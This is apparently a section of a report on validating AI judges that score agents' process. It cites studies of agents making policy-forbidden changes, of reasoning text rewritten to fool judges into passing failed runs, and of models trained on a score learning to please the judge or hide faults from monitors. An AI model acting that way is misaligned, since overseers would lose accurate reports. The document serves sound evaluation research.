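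A judge can give consistent verdicts and still disagree with people. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring also has faults, so the human labels are better evidence. Two annotators labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed 6 without the document. When given it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

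A simple rule that doesn't use a model caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. The rule requires an answer key, so a company couldn't use it on live customers, but it is a useful minimum standard for a judge.

An overall agreement rate can hide a judge's failure to catch violations. A judge that passed all 120 conversations would agree with the annotators about forbidden changes 91% of the time, but it would catch none of those changes. Evaluators should also test each criterion separately. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether a coding agent had exhausted its resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log.

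A process score isn't ready for use if the judge disagrees with people clearly more often than people disagree with each other. It also isn't ready if the judge misses most cases of the fault that matters, even when overall agreement is high.

### Planted errors

People miss errors too, so evaluators also test judges on errors whose location they know. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had marked every step as correct. They had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the step before. One rewrite changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

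Three judge models then did two tasks. In one, they saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to find the bad step. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
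| Single step: original steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: original solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, partly because it also flagged almost three in ten correct ones. False alarms were more common on whole solutions, with GPT-4.1 flagging more than half of those that had no planted error. The human labellers may have missed a few real mistakes, but surely not in half of the solutions.

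Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the judges' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference rating of 2.2. The reference came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps, not from a human. Random deletion also removes some steps that a reader could easily fill in. Still, all three judges overrated incomplete solutions at every level of deletion, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the reference. A process score from such a judge could reward a model for skipping the hard part of a proof.

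A judge's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) altered one step at a time in correct customer-service runs, and four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply had no evidence of these faults, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind. It flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often, so the difference between the two rates, which Mohammadi recommends reporting, was zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies.

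Newer judges have also done badly on harder material. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in the work of research agents and tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the altered version, and a tie counted as a failure. The best judge succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors and 54.5% of tool-use errors. Because a judge that overlooks an error will often give equal scores, a success rate near 50% doesn't mean that the judge was guessing. Scoring individual steps instead of the whole run raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors from 37% to 56%, and Gemini's from 24% to 55%.

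A planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one, so Yeadon and colleagues used mistakes that models had made on their own. They tested eight AI models as judges, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, on 237 physics solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, was 64%, where guessing would give 50%. It rose to 80% when the judges were given the right answer. But having the answer helped them catch flawed reasoning only when the final answer was wrong, with no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a mistake.

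The researchers then told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, although the reasoning hadn't changed. This suggests that a judge with the answer key relies heavily on checking the answer, which the outcome score already covers. ProofGrader's errors without a full reference solution suggest that providing one is more useful. To show whether a judge checks the reasoning, the test needs plenty of solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. An evaluator should abandon the score if the judge flags these hardly more often than it flags sound solutions.

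### Changing only the reasoning text

Evaluators can also keep an agent's actions the same and change what it wrote about them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) did this with 800 web-browsing runs and nine judge models. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning to make the runs look more successful, but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. With the most effective kind of rewriting, the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V judged successful rose by 20 to 30 percentage points.

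Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the rise from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Judges with similar accuracy on the original runs differed in how much the rewriting affected them, so this test is still needed when a judge does well in the comparison with human graders.

These nine judges date from 2025 or earlier. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that fluent reasoning still misled strong judges, though less than weak ones. A newer test was more reassuring. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol code patches that had failed, with and without the agent's closing message. Including the message changed the share of patches they wrongly accepted by −1.5 to +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But nobody had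 written these messages to mislead a judge, so the result doesn't show that newer judges would resist deliberate manipulation.

If rewriting the model's reasoning changes many of the judge's verdicts from failure to success, the judge should score actions without seeing the reasoning. Evaluators can score the reasoning separately and have the judge check each claim against the log.

### Success on new tasks

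If a process score measures ability, it should help predict how models do on tasks they haven't attempted. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a weaker form of this test. A panel of judge models counted defects in one model's solutions to competition problems. Solutions with wrong answers had 2.31 fatal defects on average, and those with right answers had 0.17. This is encouraging, but the defect counts and the answers came from the same solutions. Hard problems produce both more wrong answers and more defects, and a judge that works out the right answer may look for a fault in any solution that reaches a different one.

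A better test splits the tasks into two sets. The evaluator calculates outcome and process scores on the first set, then checks whether models with the same outcome score but better process scores do better on the second. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on human problem-solving logs. The two sets should have different graders if possible. Otherwise a fault in the shared grader, such as missing answers outside a box, can make a formatting habit look like ability.

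If the process score adds nothing to the prediction, the evaluator shouldn't use it to adjust an ability estimate. It may still support a claim about conduct if it predicts conduct on new tasks, such as whether an agent will verify the next customer's identity.

### How judge error distorts a ranking

Suppose two agents each succeed on 40% of tasks. The judge recognises every success, but it also passes 10% of the first agent's failures and 30% of the second's. If $p$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of successes that the judge passes and $f$ is the share of failures that it passes, the measured success rate is

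$$q = tp + f(1-p)$$

The first agent's measured rate is $0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.60 = 46\%$, and the second's is $0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 58\%$. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the judge. To match the second agent's measured rate, the first would have to actually succeed on 53% of tasks. The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no process score, such as the share of solutions in which every step is valid.

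A single accuracy figure for the judge wouldn't show whether it tends to be too strict or too lenient. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found both tendencies among judges on the cases that misled nearly every method.

If the evaluator knows the error rates, the formula can be reversed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

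$$\hat p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

For the second agent, the formula correctly gives $(0.58-0.30)/(1-0.30) = 40\%$. But an evaluator who had measured the error rates only on the first agent would calculate $(0.58-0.10)/(1-0.10) = 53\%$, and the false gap between the agents would grow from 12 points to 13.

In practice the damage can be much greater. Li compared judges' verdicts on code patches with test results for 35 agents on 250 software problems. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on the agent. All three judges accepted more failures from more capable agents, even on the same problems, perhaps because those agents' failed patches look more convincing. When Li corrected a new version's score with the old version's error rates, the average error in comparing the two rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

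Li recommends checking both agents' results on the same random sample of tasks. With 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two agents was about 15 points wide, and adding the judge's verdicts on the other tasks narrowed it by only about 5%. Comparing agents with similar scores therefore requires checking far more than 80 tasks, even with the judge's verdicts.

### The same model in another scaffold

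An evaluator has to run a model in more than one scaffold before claiming that a process score describes the model rather than an agent. Process scores are especially sensitive to the choice of scaffold. For example, a scaffold that condenses the history may delete the steps that a judge needs to see.

Suppose models A and B score 80 and 70 for checking their work in one scaffold. If both lose 15 points in another scaffold, an evaluator can still compare them as long as both use the same scaffold. But if A falls to 65 and B rises to 75, the ranking depends on the scaffold, and it would be wrong to publish it as a ranking of models rather than of complete agents.

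Judges may also react to a new scaffold when performance has barely changed. One update Li studied combined a new scaffold with a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini judged the new version 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol judged it 9.6 points better. Because the scaffold and the configuration changed together, the comparison can't show which one misled the judges. An evaluator could find out by changing one at a time.

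### Equal meaning across model families

Educational testers check for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is harder for one group than for equally able people in another. Zumbo and colleagues mention a study of a Turkish school examination in which 5.56% of the items gave sighted students an unfair advantage over students with visual impairments. They also describe an extension of the method to response times, but warn that times may not behave like scores.

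Process scores for AI models can have the same problem. Suppose two models solve the same 60 problems out of 100, and experts who can read all their reasoning consider it equally sound. One developer publishes the full reasoning, while the other publishes a summary that leaves out a third of the steps. A judge that gives a mark for each required step awards the first model 90% and the second 60%, entirely because of what the developers chose to publish. A model could also lose marks because it writes little, as Grok 4 may have done on IneqMath, or because it works out more without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra can.

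Other rubrics could favour the terse model. A judge that only looks for errors can't find one in a step that was left out, and the judges in *C²-Faith* often failed to notice missing steps. An evaluator can measure the effect of length by having an expert shorten some sound solutions without removing anything essential, then grading both versions. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes the reverse test of adding useless steps to a run to see whether the judge prefers the longer version. If some reasoning is hidden, the fairest comparison is to ask both models for a complete written solution and grade that.

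Li found that an AI judge reversed the ranking of two models on tau-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by the final state of the database, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. In every conversation, Claude messaged the customer and called a tool in the same turn at least once. GPT-4o did this in fewer than half of its successful conversations. The shop's policy forbids it, but doing so doesn't affect the database. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

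The judge was right that Claude had broken the rule. Its verdicts would be defensible as a measure of compliance, but they were a poor measure of whether the customer's request had succeeded. The judge's stated reasons suggest that the rule explains only part of the reversal.

Matching models on ability is difficult. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that the usual method for comparing language versions of a benchmark requires groups of equal ability, but language itself affects how well a model performs. Comparing model families poses a similar problem, because matching them on outcome scores assumes that those scores are fair to every family. Experts' ratings of complete solutions are a useful second basis for matching. If equally good work from one family still gets lower process scores, the evaluator shouldn't use the score to compare families until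 the cause is clear.

### When the score starts to count

A score can pass every test and then stop measuring what it was meant to measure because people have a reason to raise it. Researchers often measure online learning from log files. *A review of main issues regarding validity, reliability, generalizability, transferability, and applicability* (Hershkovitz and Alexandron, 2025) describes learners who open extra accounts to collect the right answers and then enter them from their main account, so their logs show quick, successful work. When Alexandron and other researchers repeated a highly cited study, they found that cheating could explain the high achievement that the original study had attributed to active learning.

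Coaching can change a process score without cheating. A teacher who knew how PISA scores experimentation could train students to move one slider at a time. Some students would learn why this isolates a slider's effect and others would learn only the movement, but their logs would look the same. A tester could tell the two groups apart with a problem where the drilled routine doesn't work, such as one where two controls affect the result only in combination.

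Developers can do something similar on a much larger scale by training a model on the process score itself. This can help, as Uesato and colleagues found with feedback on each step, but it can also teach the model to write what the judge scores highly. In 2025 work that Yeadon and colleagues cite, OpenAI found that penalising visible reasoning during training can hide a fault without removing it. Either way, a score used in training is no longer independent evidence about the trained model.

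Evaluators therefore need a measure that developers don't train on, such as experts' ratings of fresh runs. If the process score keeps rising from one model to the next while those ratings and success on new tasks stay flat, the score no longer measures what it used to. Regrading a fixed set of old runs won't reveal this because, as Li points out, it shows whether the judge has changed but not whether the judge makes new mistakes on a new agent's work.

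### What to publish

Readers need enough material to recalculate the result under other assumptions. A report with a process score should include:

- the raw outcome of every attempt at every task, before the evaluator removes any tasks or penalises any runs
- the process scores, separate from the outcomes and broken down by criterion
- the judge model's version, its full prompt and everything else it saw
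- the rates at which the judge passed bad work and rejected good work, for each agent, with the number of runs that people checked and how often those people agreed
- the scaffold's version, tools and instructions
- the limits on tokens, time and steps, the reasoning effort, the cost, and the number of runs that reached a limit
- the logs, including failed runs

It is easy to omit whether the judge could see the right answer, but this affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed less with the reference scoring of tool calls when they could see the correct calls.

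Im released the traces, code, prompts, human labels and records of how annotators settled disagreements, so anyone can test a new judge on the same conversations. Some evaluators can't publish this much, because their logs may contain private data, test answers or reasoning that the developer withholds. They can still publish the scores and error rates, and let qualified outsiders examine a random sample of the logs under agreed terms.
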